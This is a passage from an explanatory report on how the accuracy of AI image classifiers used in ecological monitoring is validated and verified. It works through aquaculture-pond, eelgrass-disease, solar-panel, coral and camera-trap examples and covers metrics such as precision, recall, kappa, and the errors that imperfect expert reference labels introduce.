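# Trust and verification of AI-assisted image classification in ecological and environmental monitoring

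## What automated image labels are and what they are used for

In automated image classification, a computer model assigns a class, or label, such as "pond" or "no pond", to an image or part of one. Ecologists and environmental agencies turned to these models because satellites, scanners and cameras now produce images faster than specialists can read them. *Surveying the deep* (Trotter, Griffiths and Whittle, 2025), a review of the field, reports that identifying the organisms in one photograph of the sea floor can take hours. Daniel Thornton, an ecologist quoted in Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026), says researchers usually wait six to seven months for a team of students to sort one project's wildlife camera images before analysis can begin.

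A model does the same sorting in days or minutes, but it makes mistakes. Nobody looks at most of the images afterwards, so people who use the labels need another way to judge how reliable they are.

### Four sources of images

Fish farming is growing quickly in the Amazon basin, but no comprehensive record shows where the ponds are. In 2023 Greenstreet, Fan and colleagues tried to find them in free satellite images of Brazil (*Detecting Aquaculture with Deep Learning in a Low-Data Setting*). They cut the images into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, each covering 320 by 320 metres of ground, and trained models to classify whether the water in a tile belonged to a fish farm. This is difficult because some Amazonian ponds are neat rectangles, but others are dammed stretches of stream or converted natural lakes.

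Eelgrass, a flowering plant that forms underwater meadows along temperate coasts, suffers from a wasting disease that leaves dark-rimmed lesions on its leaves. *Disease surveillance by artificial intelligence links eelgrass wasting disease to ocean warming* (Aoki, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey along the Pacific coast of North America. The researchers cut one leaf from each sampled shoot, scraped it clean and scanned it between plastic sheets. A program called EeLISA then labelled every pixel as healthy tissue, lesion or background. A leaf with at least two square millimetres of lesion counted as diseased.

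Individual owners install solar panels on private roofs piecemeal, and official registers may miss some. Aerial photographs offer an independent way to find them. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, ran a panel detector over aerial images of continental France and got 589,623 detections.

Wildlife cameras, which take a picture when something moves in front of them, provide some of the best evidence on how label errors affect ecological results. Their collections can also contain far more records of some species than of others. In *CamAgent*, Deng, Song and colleagues (2026) used 1,376,017 records of five species from a national park in northeast China, of which only 7,745 were of tigers.

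A label can apply to a whole image (classification in the strict sense), a box drawn around an object (detection) or each pixel (segmentation). For most purposes in this report, the result can be reduced to a yes or no about whether a target such as a pond, disease, panel or tiger is present.

### From picture to result

The eelgrass project shows the usual sequence of steps. After the leaves were scanned, experts labelled 1,036 of the scans by hand. Rappazzo, Eisenlord and colleagues estimated in *EeLISA* (2021) that an expert needs at least 30 minutes to label a scan of one to ten leaves, or about 50 hours for a single survey. Labels like these, which are treated as correct in a test, are called reference labels. They usually come from an expert and sometimes from a field visit. Experts disagree with one another, so a reference label may be wrong.

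The team then split the scans. It used 789 for training, in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's labels come close to the experts', and held back the other 247. The held-back scans matter because a model can score very well on images it has in effect memorised. Measuring agreement with reference labels on images outside the training set is validation. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean the images they use to choose between versions of a model before the final test. That is a narrower sense of the word.)

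The system is then used on new images, which can differ from the ones it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift, and a system that scored well before the shift may do less well after it. EeLISA's training scans came from the San Juan Islands in Washington State, while the later survey covered 32 meadows spread over 3,500 kilometres. Aoki and colleagues therefore did a second validation on a small sample from the survey. They had an expert label one randomly chosen scan from each meadow and compared the results with EeLISA's.

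Verification, unlike validation, means checking particular outputs. EeLISA displays each scan in a web browser with its predictions overlaid in colour, and an expert can accept or redraw the outlines. The corrected scans are then used for further training. Validation gives an expected error rate, which is the only information available about the accuracy of labels nobody checks. Verification can correct individual labels, but checking a few outputs that someone happened to notice does not give an error rate.

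In the last step, a program turns the labels into a result. For eelgrass, that means the share of plants infected (prevalence) and the share of leaf area covered by lesions (severity). For ponds, the result may be a map, and for solar panels, it may be a national total.

### The models that do the labelling

Many systems in use are purpose-trained classifiers, which learn from a large set of labelled images similar to those they will later classify. EeLISA is a small one. SpeciesNet, Google's model for wildlife cameras, is a very large one, trained on over 65 million images to choose among more than 2,000 labels. It first draws a box around any animal it detects and then classifies what is inside the box (Sharma and Zhao, 2026, *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*). A country filter removes species that do not live where the picture was taken, so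 an animal in an Australian picture cannot be labelled a lion. Other classifiers specialise by region, such as *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which covers 61 animal classes in African tropical forests and was trained and validated on about 1.5 million photographs and 243,000 videos.

Few projects have that many labels. Those that don't can start from a pretrained image encoder, a network that has already learned from a very large general image collection to turn any picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The ecologist needs only enough labelled examples to train a small classifier on those numbers. Sometimes even less is needed. Raine and Fischer report in *AI-Driven Marine Robotics* that one such encoder, DINOv2, can outline several coral species without any pretraining on underwater images.

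The most recent systems for labelling images use large multimodal models, which take both text and images and answer in text. *AiSciVision* (Hogan, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Given a satellite image, the system finds the most similar labelled image with a pond and the most similar one without, and gives GPT-4o all three. GPT-4o can then request a zoom or pan before it returns a label, a confidence value and a written record of its steps. *AI-enhanced remote sensing for aquaculture monitoring in the Amazon* (Pacheco, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, trained and validated on PlanetScope satellite images and known pond locations in the Brazilian state of Rondônia.

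A workflow can include a language model but use a different model to label the images. In Deng and colleagues' system, a language model selects which analyses to run based on the researcher's question, SpeciesNet identifies the animals, and ordinary code calculates every number.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Models usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. The user picks a threshold, say 0.7, and ignores labels that score below it. A higher threshold generally removes more wrong labels, but also some right ones. Labels scored 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time unless someone has tested the model's calibration, which is how closely its scores match the share of labels that are right.

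With the threshold fixed, each image falls into one of four groups. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 satellite tiles, of which 50 contain ponds. It flags 60 tiles as containing ponds, and 40 of those do.

| | Pond present | No pond | All tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 20 false positives | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 930 true negatives | 940 |
| All tiles | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

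Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flagged tiles that really have a pond: 40 / 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of pond tiles that the model flags: 40 / 50, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall alone does not give a model a good F1 score.

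The 97% accuracy makes the model look better than it is. Because 950 of the 1,000 tiles have no pond, a program that always answered "no pond" would be 95% accurate without finding any. Hogan and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested CLIP, a general image encoder, by having it match satellite images to verbal descriptions without any training on ponds. On 100 test images, it scored 82% accuracy but an F1 of zero, because it correctly identified no ponds and all 82 of its correct answers were "no pond". Their full system's accuracy was only 10 percentage points higher, at 92%, but its F1 was 0.81.

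Precision also depends on how common the target is. Suppose the same model is used in a region where only 5 tiles in 1,000 have ponds, and it still catches 80% of ponds and wrongly flags about 2% of the other tiles. It finds 4 ponds and raises about 21 false alarms, so precision drops from 67% to 16% although the model has not changed. Test sets often contain far more of the target than the landscape does. About 20% of the images in the pond collection that Hogan and colleagues used contained ponds, so precision measured on that collection is a poor guide to precision in a region where ponds are rare.

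### One error, several uses

Whether 67% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the labels next.

Sometimes an agency acts on a single record. *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, 2020) describes how regulators could use satellite images in enforcement. If inspectors visit all 60 flagged tiles in the example, they will find no pond at 20 of them, but those visits will correct the labels. If the agency instead sends penalties based on the labels alone, it will penalize 20 landowners for ponds that do not exist. Neither approach catches the 10 ponds that were not flagged.

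A map needs every label to be correct, but a total can be close to correct despite many wrong labels, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel. The 60 flagged tiles overstate the true count of 50 by only a fifth, even though 30 labels are wrong. Had there been 10 errors of each kind, the total would have been exact and the map still wrong in 20 places. The French solar study shows a similar pattern, though there the suspect records are the grid operator's. After correcting the detections for known error rates, Kasmi and colleagues estimated a national capacity that matched the operator's records within 3.3%, but in the department of Corse-du-Sud those records held only 39% of the estimated capacity. The records could therefore be adequate for planning national supply but not for planning the local grid in Corsica.

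A steady error does little harm when labels are used to measure a trend. A model that finds 80% of ponds every year will still report twice as many when the number of ponds doubles, provided its false alarms stay in proportion. An error that changes over time can create a false trend. If sharper images raise recall from 80% to 90%, the count of correctly flagged ponds rises by an eighth even if the number of ponds stays the same. Rappazzo and colleagues, whose system let ecologists compare eelgrass disease before, during and after a marine heat wave, point out that a trained model with frozen parameters always gives the same output for the same scan, while a tired expert may not. This consistency is an advantage for measuring trends, as long as the scans themselves stay comparable.

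Researchers can also use labels to look for statistical relationships. Aoki and colleagues found that the share of infected plants was three times higher where summer water was unusually warm. Labelling errors unrelated to temperature would mostly make such a link harder to detect. Errors that rose with temperature could create a false link, for instance if leaves dried out more on warm shores and the model mistook the damage for disease. The single hand-labelled scan from each meadow offers some protection against large errors of this kind, but not much. *AI-powered analysis uncovers marine herbivores' impact on eelgrass disease spread* (Project Seagrass, 2025) describes later work with AI-labelled leaves that links the disease to grazing animals. Researchers would need to check that the model had not mistaken grazing scars for lesions.

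*Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images is impacted by training* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison here of different uses of wildlife camera labels. Bevan and colleagues calculated the same ecological measures from expert labels and from a model's labels, using one Kenyan and one Nepalese image collection. They also deliberately degraded the training data to see which measures would be affected. Estimates of the number of species per camera were robust, even when 10% of the training labels were wrong or half the training images were removed. This makes sense because one correct image is enough to record a species as present. Estimates of how an individual species' presence responds to people and when the species is active were less robust, especially for less common species and those that resemble another animal. A few false positives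 can distort these estimates. For example, if a daytime animal is sometimes labelled as a similar-looking nocturnal species, the nocturnal species will appear to be active during the day. Meliane, Holmes and colleagues (2026) also warn that false positives can substantially bias estimates of daily activity.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system's labels are good. A system is trustworthy if its labels are in fact good enough for a given purpose. Validation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but it may not change how much people trust the system. Reliance is acting on the system's output. An ecologist with a million photographs and no assistants may rely on a model she does not much trust, while a colleague who trusts the same model may still check every picture of a rare cat. Whether someone relies on a system too much or too little depends on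 the use.

In a study reported by Washington State University, Thornton's team worked with Google to test whether automated labels can be relied on to model where animals live. They ran SpeciesNet on camera images from Washington State, Montana and Guatemala without human review, then compared the resulting models with ones built from expert labels. The models agreed in roughly 85 to 90% of cases, and the disagreements tended to involve rare or hard-to-identify species. These results are a good reason to use unreviewed SpeciesNet labels to model where common species live, but they don't justify relying on its label for a single photograph of a possible jaguar.

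## Expert labels as the standard of comparison

Thornton's team judged SpeciesNet by how closely its results matched results built on expert labels. Most validation works this way, on the reasoning that if a model agrees with the experts, its labels are right. The argument has four premises:

1. The experts are right.
2. They agree with one another. If they don't, a model that matches one expert contradicts the next.
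3. They judged the images independently of the model.
4. The images contain enough information to decide.

The first premise would be enough if researchers could check it. Usually they can't, because they use images to avoid visiting every pond, so they rely on the other three premises as evidence for it.

### Grades of reference label

Reference labels differ in how close they come to the thing itself.

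| Reference label | What it rests on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field visit or laboratory test | The pond, plant or animal itself | High cost; a site may change between the picture and the visit |
| Consensus of several experts | Several readings of one image | Experts can share a mistake |
| One expert reading an image | A single reading | Slips, personal habits, changes of mind |
| Volunteers | Readings by people with little training | Trouble with rare or similar-looking targets |

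Labels from non-experts are not always worse. In *SeagrassFinder*, Elsäßer, Weihl and colleagues (2024) had 19 people mark underwater images from around Copenhagen as showing eelgrass or not, and found no bias in the non-experts' labels. Obvious slips, such as clicking the wrong button, made up around 8% of labels.

In *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2018) asked 27 biologists to tell apart two similar species, bobcats and Canada lynx, in photographs. They concluded that researchers who must be certain a species is present need physical or genetic evidence.

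### What an expert can tell from an image

*Human experts vs. machines in taxa recognition* (Ärje, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2017) gives a rough idea of how much less accurate experts are when they identify stream invertebrates from pictures. In a proficiency test, the Finnish Environment Institute sent ten specialists 50 specimens each, which an expert panel had already identified. Working with microscopes, the specialists got 6.1% wrong. Ärje and colleagues then photographed other specimens from 39 of the same taxonomic groups and trained a neural network on the pictures. On ten test sets of 45 or 46 specimens, the network got 11.4% wrong. Three of the specialists also worked from the test pictures and got 55.3% wrong.

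That last number makes the specialists look worse than they were. There were only three of them, they had no practice with pictures of this kind, and some of the pictures were fuzzy. They could also leave a specimen blank or name only a broader group, while the network always had to give its most specific answer. The scoring counted both blanks and broader names as errors, and blanks alone account for 29 of the specialists' 76 errors.

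Still, the network did far better on the same pictures, so the pictures contained more information than the specialists could use. The network could learn to use it because its training labels came from a group of taxonomists who had identified the specimens. If the team had instead used the three specialists' labels from the pictures as its reference, many of the network's correct labels would have counted as mistakes.

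In other cases the information isn't in the picture. According to *CoralscapesV2* (2026), a collection of labelled reef images, many corals vary so much in shape that nobody can identify them to species or genus from imagery. Even a good photograph may not show the part of an animal needed to identify it. Gooliaff and Hodges showed experts two photographs of the same cat, and most called it a lynx in the first and a bobcat in the second.

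Oysters pose a further problem because a dead one can look alive. Campbell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI currently capable of identifying wild oysters?*, compared ODYSSEE, a model that detects live oysters in underwater images, with five biologists who often work with oysters and five people with little experience of them. All labelled the same 150 images of a reef in Delaware. The model took 40 seconds, while the experts took 2.3 hours on average and the non-experts 4.5 hours. The team then compared every marked object in 30 randomly chosen images. The model's accuracy was 63%, the experts' 73% and the non-experts' 76%.

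I would not conclude from this that novices know oysters better than biologists do.

Nobody had counted the live oysters on the reef, so an object was classed as a live oyster if at least three annotators had marked it as one. The annotators were therefore assessed against labels they had helped set. The accuracy measure also favors annotators who mark few objects, and the non-experts marked the fewest. By this standard, 190 of the 281 objects were not live oysters, so an annotator who marked nothing would have scored 68%, better than the model.

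Calculated from the reported accuracies, the model's detection rate for the 91 reference oysters was 47%, against 48% for the average expert, but the model raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The study is therefore good evidence that ODYSSEE marks more objects than people do, but weak evidence about how many live oysters anyone found. Campbell and colleagues point out that sediment holds some dead oysters shut. These look alive in any image, though a person holding one can notice its odd weight or the sound it makes when knocked against a live oyster. The team writes that hand counts would be a better test, but would be difficult and costly.

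### How often experts agree

In *Underwater Uncertainty*, Humblot-Renaux, Johansen and colleagues (2024) asked three marine biologists and three computer vision researchers to label the same 3,290 video frames of the seabed in Jammer Bay, off Denmark, a collection called JAMBO. They could choose sand, stone reef (stones covering more than 30% of the seabed) or "bad", for frames too poor to judge. All six agreed on 74% of the frames, and any two agreed on 83 to 91%. Professional background made no clear difference to who agreed with whom.

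Much of the disagreement was about what 30% cover looks like. One biologist labelled about 10 frames as stone for every 100 labelled as sand, and another labelled about 19. The choice of expert could therefore nearly double the apparent extent of the reef.

Disagreement between two people who label the same frames limits their average accuracy. When they give a frame different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so a pair who agree on 83% of frames cannot average more than 91.5% accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) develops bounds of this type. Agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because two people can give the same wrong label.

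Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one label is very common. Two people who call nearly everything sand will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 frames:

| | B: stone | B: sand | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: stone | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: sand | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 frames. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, both would have said stone on 0.12 × 0.14 = 1.7% of frames and sand on 0.88 × 0.86 = 75.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 77.4%, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the annotators covered:

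kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.900 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

This dependence on the mix of labels makes kappas hard to compare between surveys. Gooliaff and Hodges used Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two people, and got 0.64 across 259 images. Kappa was 0.77 for winter images and 0.36 for summer ones, probably because lynx turn browner in summer and look more like bobcats. But when the experts labelled images from northern British Columbia without knowing the location, kappa was only 0.04, against 0.55 for southern images. The experts were unanimous on two of the 20 northern images and one of the 20 southern ones, so they hardly disagreed more about the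 northern set. Kappa was more likely low there because bobcats are probably absent from the north. If nearly every picture shows a lynx, chance agreement is already very high.

A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. *If AI writes the paper, who validates the plankton?* describes how plankton specialists long classified *Acartia margalefi* as *Acartia clausi*, until a formal description separated the two species in 1976. Before then, specialists could have agreed on every specimen of *A. margalefi* and mislabeled all of them.

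Experts don't always agree with themselves, either. Ten weeks after the first round, Gooliaff and Hodges showed their experts 40 of the same images again without telling them. Each expert changed seven labels on average, and none gave all 40 images the same label as before.

*ReefNet* (Felemban, Battach and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent check on coral labels, pooled about 925,000 labels that many separate groups had made on the online platform CoralNet. Ten specialists reviewed 8,962 of them and judged 73% correct. The other 27% includes both wrong labels and images that the reviewers found too poor or too hard to decide. The team then dropped the sources and coral groups with the worst results, which left 479,027 labels and raised agreement among the remaining reviewed examples to 92%. That figure probably overstates how often specialists would agree with the unreviewed labels, because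 the team used the same examples, only about ten for each group of labels, to decide which groups to keep and to calculate the 92%.

Felemban and colleagues also write that their reviewers are "not inherently superior" to the original annotators. If so, the 73% figure measures agreement between two sets of experts, and some of the corrections may be wrong.

### What reference errors do to a model's score

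Researchers usually assume that their reference labels are perfect. Foody (2024) used simulations in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* to show that errors in these labels can substantially bias measured accuracy.

Suppose there are two classes, the model is right with probability a, and the expert is right with probability r. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to be wrong on images the model gets wrong. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give:

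measured agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With two classes and independent errors, a model that is right 95% of the time, tested against the labels of an expert who is right 90% of the time, scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A perfect model would score 90%. A model can therefore be more accurate than the expert and still score below the expert's actual accuracy.

If r is known, the formula can run backwards:

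a = (measured agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

With the numbers above, that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 95%. At r = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because agreement with someone who is guessing provides no information.

Errors in the reference labels can lower measured recall much more than measured overall accuracy when the target is rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The classifier is right on 80% of both positives and negatives, and the reference is right on 90% of both. The reference marks 90 of the 100 true positives but wrongly marks 90 of the 900 negatives, so half of its positives are false. Measured against this reference, the classifier's recall is 50% instead of 80%.

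All of this depends on the third premise, that the model's errors are independent of the expert's. Shared errors raise the score instead. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, and a model repeats all of the expert's mistakes and adds its own on another 5% of images. The model is right 85% of the time but agrees with the expert on 95% of images. With independent errors, the same 85% accuracy would have produced a score of 78%. In the land-cover scenarios of *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, a 10% error in the reference data made recall look 18.5% too low when errors were independent and 12.3% too high when they were correlated.

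A model and the experts it is compared with can share errors in several ways. Both may miss the same thing in a murky image. Experts may create the reference labels by correcting the model's output, as happened with some eelgrass scans, or may see the model's suggestion before they decide. A model also learns from the mistakes in its training labels, so if the experts who label the data mistake salt pans for fish ponds, the model will too.

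The JAMBO results suggest that a model can closely learn one person's labelling habits. Simple classifiers trained on the labels of the team's most experienced biologist scored 95 to 97% against that biologist on other randomly chosen frames (average F1 for sand and stone). The human annotators averaged 86%. Learning to label frames as this biologist would is useful if the biologist is right about the seabed, but misleading otherwise.

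### Making the reference better

Asking several people is the most common remedy, and it works well against slips and individual habits. Gooliaff and Hodges calculated that the majority view of five experts had a better than 90% chance of matching the majority view of all 27, and that eleven experts were needed for a 95% chance. They also checked the majority view against location for 102 images taken where only one of the two cats is known to live. The majority named the expected species in 99 of these images and chose "unknown" for the other three.

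Combining labels from several people doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026), 104 volunteers outlined objects such as rocks and mugs in images of clear and cloudy water. The correct outlines used for comparison came from clear pictures of the same scenes. In clear water, the volunteers' combined outlines included every object. In very cloudy water, nearly all the volunteers missed some of the same objects, so the combined outlines missed them too.

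An "unsure" option stops people from turning a guess into a reference label. Gooliaff and Hodges's experts chose "unknown" for 11% of their labels, even though all the photographs were of good quality. But people differ in when they use the option. In JAMBO, a majority of the six annotators called 179 frames "bad", but all six did so for only six frames. Confidence can also mislead. The volunteers who began with the cloudiest water reported more confidence in those images than volunteers who had seen clearer images first, but they outlined the objects less well.

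An annotator who is unsure of a species can label a broader group instead. In *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025), an expert who could not choose between two moth families could enter both, and the team then treated only their shared order, Lepidoptera, as a confident label.

A classifier's score depends partly on how researchers handle disputed images. Elsäßer and colleagues removed images with conflicting labels from their eelgrass collection, which leaves a cleaner but easier test. In JAMBO, classifiers scored 99% when the team trained and tested them only on frames with unanimous labels, and 92 to 94% when it used all frames and gave each its majority label. Monitoring programmes will also have disputed frames to classify, so the lower scores are a better guide to performance in use.

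Another option is to keep the disagreement in the label. If four of six annotators say sand and two say stone, the label becomes 67% sand and 33% stone. *Fuzzy Overclustering* (2021) describes such labels for 12,280 plankton images that volunteers had sorted, about 30% of which had at least one dissenting vote. A model trained on these labels can learn that some images are ambiguous, and a test need not count the minority answer as an error when the vote was nearly tied. But the percentages only record votes, so if all six annotators make the same mistake, the label will assign 100% to the wrong class.

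Checking a random subsample in the field can expose shared mistakes. It also provides an imprecise estimate of r for the formula above. If an expert is right at 90 of 100 visited sites, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With a measured agreement of 86%, putting 84% and 96% into the formula gives a model accuracy anywhere from 89% to an impossible 103%. Comparing the model's labels directly with the field findings is better. If the model is right at 95 of the 100 sites, the margin is about four points, and the comparison doesn't depend on the expert's errors being independent.

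### When consistency is enough

Someone who only wants to follow a trend may argue that none of this matters much, because a steady error leaves the trend intact and a fixed model, unlike the lynx experts, won't label the same image differently from one survey to the next. Campbell and colleagues make a similar argument for ODYSSEE. They say it isn't accurate enough to count live oysters, but a relative measure of abundance could still help people choose where to harvest or add shell to a reef.

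But the error may not stay constant when conditions change. In the cloudy-water experiment, people missed more objects as visibility fell, so a murky year could look like a decline in eelgrass. As image quality improved, the ODYSSEE model became less accurate, while the human annotators became more accurate.

Comparing the model with an expert every year may not reveal a false decline in the meadow. If both miss the same patches in murky water, their agreement stays high while the count drops. To detect the error, someone has to check the meadow itself in both clear and murky years, or photograph the same patches under both conditions.

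## Measuring error, with seagrass as the example

Researchers who have reference labels still need to decide how to count a model's mistakes. Suppose EeLISA, a program that detects wasting disease on scanned eelgrass leaves, draws a lesion slightly too large. It mislabels some pixels and overstates the damage, but still correctly classifies the leaf as diseased. This mistake matters a lot to someone measuring how fast lesions grow, but not to someone estimating the share of infected plants.

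### EeLISA's seven measures

Rappazzo and colleagues scored EeLISA on seven measures. Each compares the model's mask (its labels for all the pixels of a scan) with the reference mask for the same scan. The results below are for UNet, the neural network the team deployed, and are averaged over the 247 test scans and five training runs.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dice score | Twice the overlap of the two outlines, divided by the sum of their areas | 0.917 |
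| Jaccard score | The overlap, divided by the area that either outline covers | 0.874 |
| Sensitivity | Share of a class's reference pixels that the model finds (recall) | 0.937 |
| Specificity | Share of pixels outside a class that the model keeps out of it | 0.992 |
| Severity error | Predicted minus reference severity | 0.075 |
| Absolute severity error | The same difference without its sign | 0.554 |
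| Prevalence accuracy | Agreement on whether there is any lesion at all | 96.0% |

The first four are averages over classes, which can hide weak performance on lesions. A model with Dice scores of 0.99 for background, 0.96 for healthy tissue and 0.80 for lesions would also average about 0.917.

The original table gives no unit for the severity errors. If they were fractions, the model would be off by 55% of the leaf on average, which is hardly possible with such high overlap. Aoki and colleagues give the first figure as 0.075%, so both must be percentage points.

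The two severity errors differ because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean signed error but not in the mean absolute error. If two leaves each have 10% damage and the model reports 12% and 8%, the mean signed error is zero and the mean absolute error is two percentage points. EeLISA's average over many scans was therefore almost exactly right, while a typical scan was off by about half a point. The signed error matters for estimating a meadow's mean severity, and the absolute error matters for tracking a single tagged plant. A comparison between groups also requires the errors to cancel within each group. If overestimates in Alaska offset underestimates in California, the coast-wide mean would be accurate but the difference between the two states would be wrong.

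*Towards Automated Annotation of Benthic Survey Images*, a 2015 study of coral reef photographs, drew a similar distinction. Fully automated estimates of cover were unbiased but more variable, while a method that left part of the labelling to people came close to fully manual results. The study suggests that a reef manager might use the automated estimates for a rapid assessment, while an ecologist might prefer to do the extra labelling.

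The eelgrass team's choice of network also depended on which measure they prioritized. They chose UNet because it had the lowest severity errors, which they considered most important. Another network, DeepLab, did better on five of the seven measures, including 97.3% accuracy for prevalence (the share of plants infected). DeepLab's signed error of 0.246 was only 0.17 points higher than UNet's, and UNet's error varied by more than that between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.21). The evidence for preferring UNet was therefore weak, and DeepLab looked at least as good for a study of prevalence.

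The published formula for prevalence accuracy scores a whole scan, which can hold up to ten leaves, but the accompanying text refers to single leaves. If the team scored whole scans, the error rate for individual leaves may be higher than 4%, because one correctly spotted lesion is enough to make the scan's result correct.

### Reference masks that began as predictions

EeLISA's training started from random settings, so its first masks were useless and an expert had to redraw them. The model trained on the corrected masks and made better predictions for the next batch, which then needed less correction. Brendan Rappazzo, quoted in *AI reveals scale of eelgrass vulnerability to warming, disease* (Fleischman, 2022), said a scan took half an hour at first, then ten minutes, then two, then one, until experts needed to check the output "only sporadically".

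The 1,036 scans used for training and testing came out of this loop, so some of the reference masks must be predictions that an expert corrected or simply accepted. Aoki and colleagues, however, write that a person manually labelled every pixel. A person may well have approved every mask, but someone who spends one minute on a scan that takes thirty to outline is not labelling it independently. Where the edge of a lesion is debatable, it is easiest to leave the model's line alone. A later version of the model is then scored as correct for drawing the line in the same place.

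Nobody can correct for the effect, because it is unclear how many of the 247 test masks began as nearly finished predictions. The second validation, on one hand-labelled scan from each of the 32 Pacific meadows, suggests the effect could be large. Two more experts labelled ten of those scans. EeLISA's severity estimates differed from the human labels by 1.8 points on average over all 32 scans and by 1.5 to 2 points on the ten. The three people differed from one another by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

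In the original test, EeLISA typically differed from the reference by 0.55 points, about half the difference between two people. A model can get that close by learning one annotator's habits, or because the reference was partly its own output. The two sets of scans also differ, so unfamiliar meadows or more heavily diseased leaves may explain some of the increase in error. Relabelling a few dozen of the original test scans from scratch, with the predictions hidden, would show how much of the increase is due to including the model's output in the reference.

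Aoki and colleagues call the differences between EeLISA and the experts comparable to those among people. That is fair for most purposes, though the comparison used only ten scans and EeLISA differed from the experts somewhat more than they differed from each other. An error of 1.8 percentage points is small only where disease is common. Mean severity in the Washington meadows ranged from 2% to 31%, so in the healthiest meadow the error could be nearly as large as the severity itself.

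### When a model is "perfectly consistent"

Rappazzo and colleagues write that each EeLISA measurement can be trusted to be "perfectly consistent". This is true within any single version of the model, but the team retrains it whenever a new batch arrives. Project Seagrass also quotes Rappazzo as saying that EeLISA updated immediately after two of the ecologists corrected it.

Training is partly random, so a new version of the model would differ from the old one even if it were trained on the same data. The standard deviation between the five UNet runs was 0.21 points, so retraining alone could shift mean severity by a few tenths of a point in a year when the eelgrass had not changed. Comparing the versions' test scores would not show which is better, because a quarter of each new batch is added to the test set and each version is therefore scored on different images.

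A monitoring programme can avoid both problems by recording which version produced each label and running the old scans through the new version before comparing years. This is quick with EeLISA, which processed the entire 2019 survey in under five minutes. Aoki and colleagues used a single version for all their predictions.

### What the field studies needed from EeLISA

In the 2022 study, infection and lesion area increased with unusual warmth in June, but severity did not. The calibration result of 1.8 points is for severity. The finding about infection depends instead on how often EeLISA classifies a healthy leaf as diseased or misses a diseased one.

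As a precaution, the field teams did not scan leaves with no visible damage, so EeLISA could not find false lesions on them. The researchers also counted a leaf as diseased only if the damage covered at least two square millimetres, because experts could not reliably classify smaller damage. This minimum affected fewer than 3% of leaves. DNA tests on lesions from five Washington meadows then confirmed the presence of the organism that causes the disease.

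Aoki, Ritter and colleagues (2025), in *Seagrass wasting disease prevalence and lesion area increase with invertebrate grazing*, used EeLISA on leaves from 2019 to 2021 and relied on the earlier calibration. They estimated that 64% of leaves with grazing scars were infected, against 35% of leaves without. EeLISA is very unlikely to have produced this whole difference by mistaking scars for lesions. If grazing had no effect, 35% of the scarred leaves would be infected too, and the other 29 points would have to be false alarms among the 65% that were healthy. EeLISA would have to mislabel 29 / 65, or about 45%, of those healthy leaves, even though the team trained it to separate lesions from other damage. With a more plausible false alarm rate of 10%, the share of scarred leaves infected would still be 60%. Laboratory experiments also found that grazed leaves became infected more often.

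The lesion areas are harder to interpret. The paper gives averages of 0.94 square millimetres for infected leaves with scars and 0.61 for those without, both below the earlier two-millimetre limit. Either the later study dropped the limit, or the averages are on a different scale, possibly because the analysis used logarithms. If the lesions were that small, the comparison would depend on damage that experts could not label reliably.

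Aoki, Ritter and colleagues also tested lesions from several regions for the pathogen's DNA and did not find it in every sample. They attribute this to the pathogen's uneven spread within lesions. Some dark spots could also have another cause, and comparing EeLISA's reading of a scan with a human's would not reveal this.

### Ranking images with and without eelgrass

Elsäßer and colleagues trained models to find eelgrass in video from a camera sled towed along the seabed near Copenhagen. Their dataset, SeagrassFinder, has 8,324 labelled frames from six survey lines, or transects. They kept one whole transect for the final test so that the test frames would not be near-copies of the training frames. The best model labelled 90.2% of the test frames correctly and had an AUROC of 0.959.

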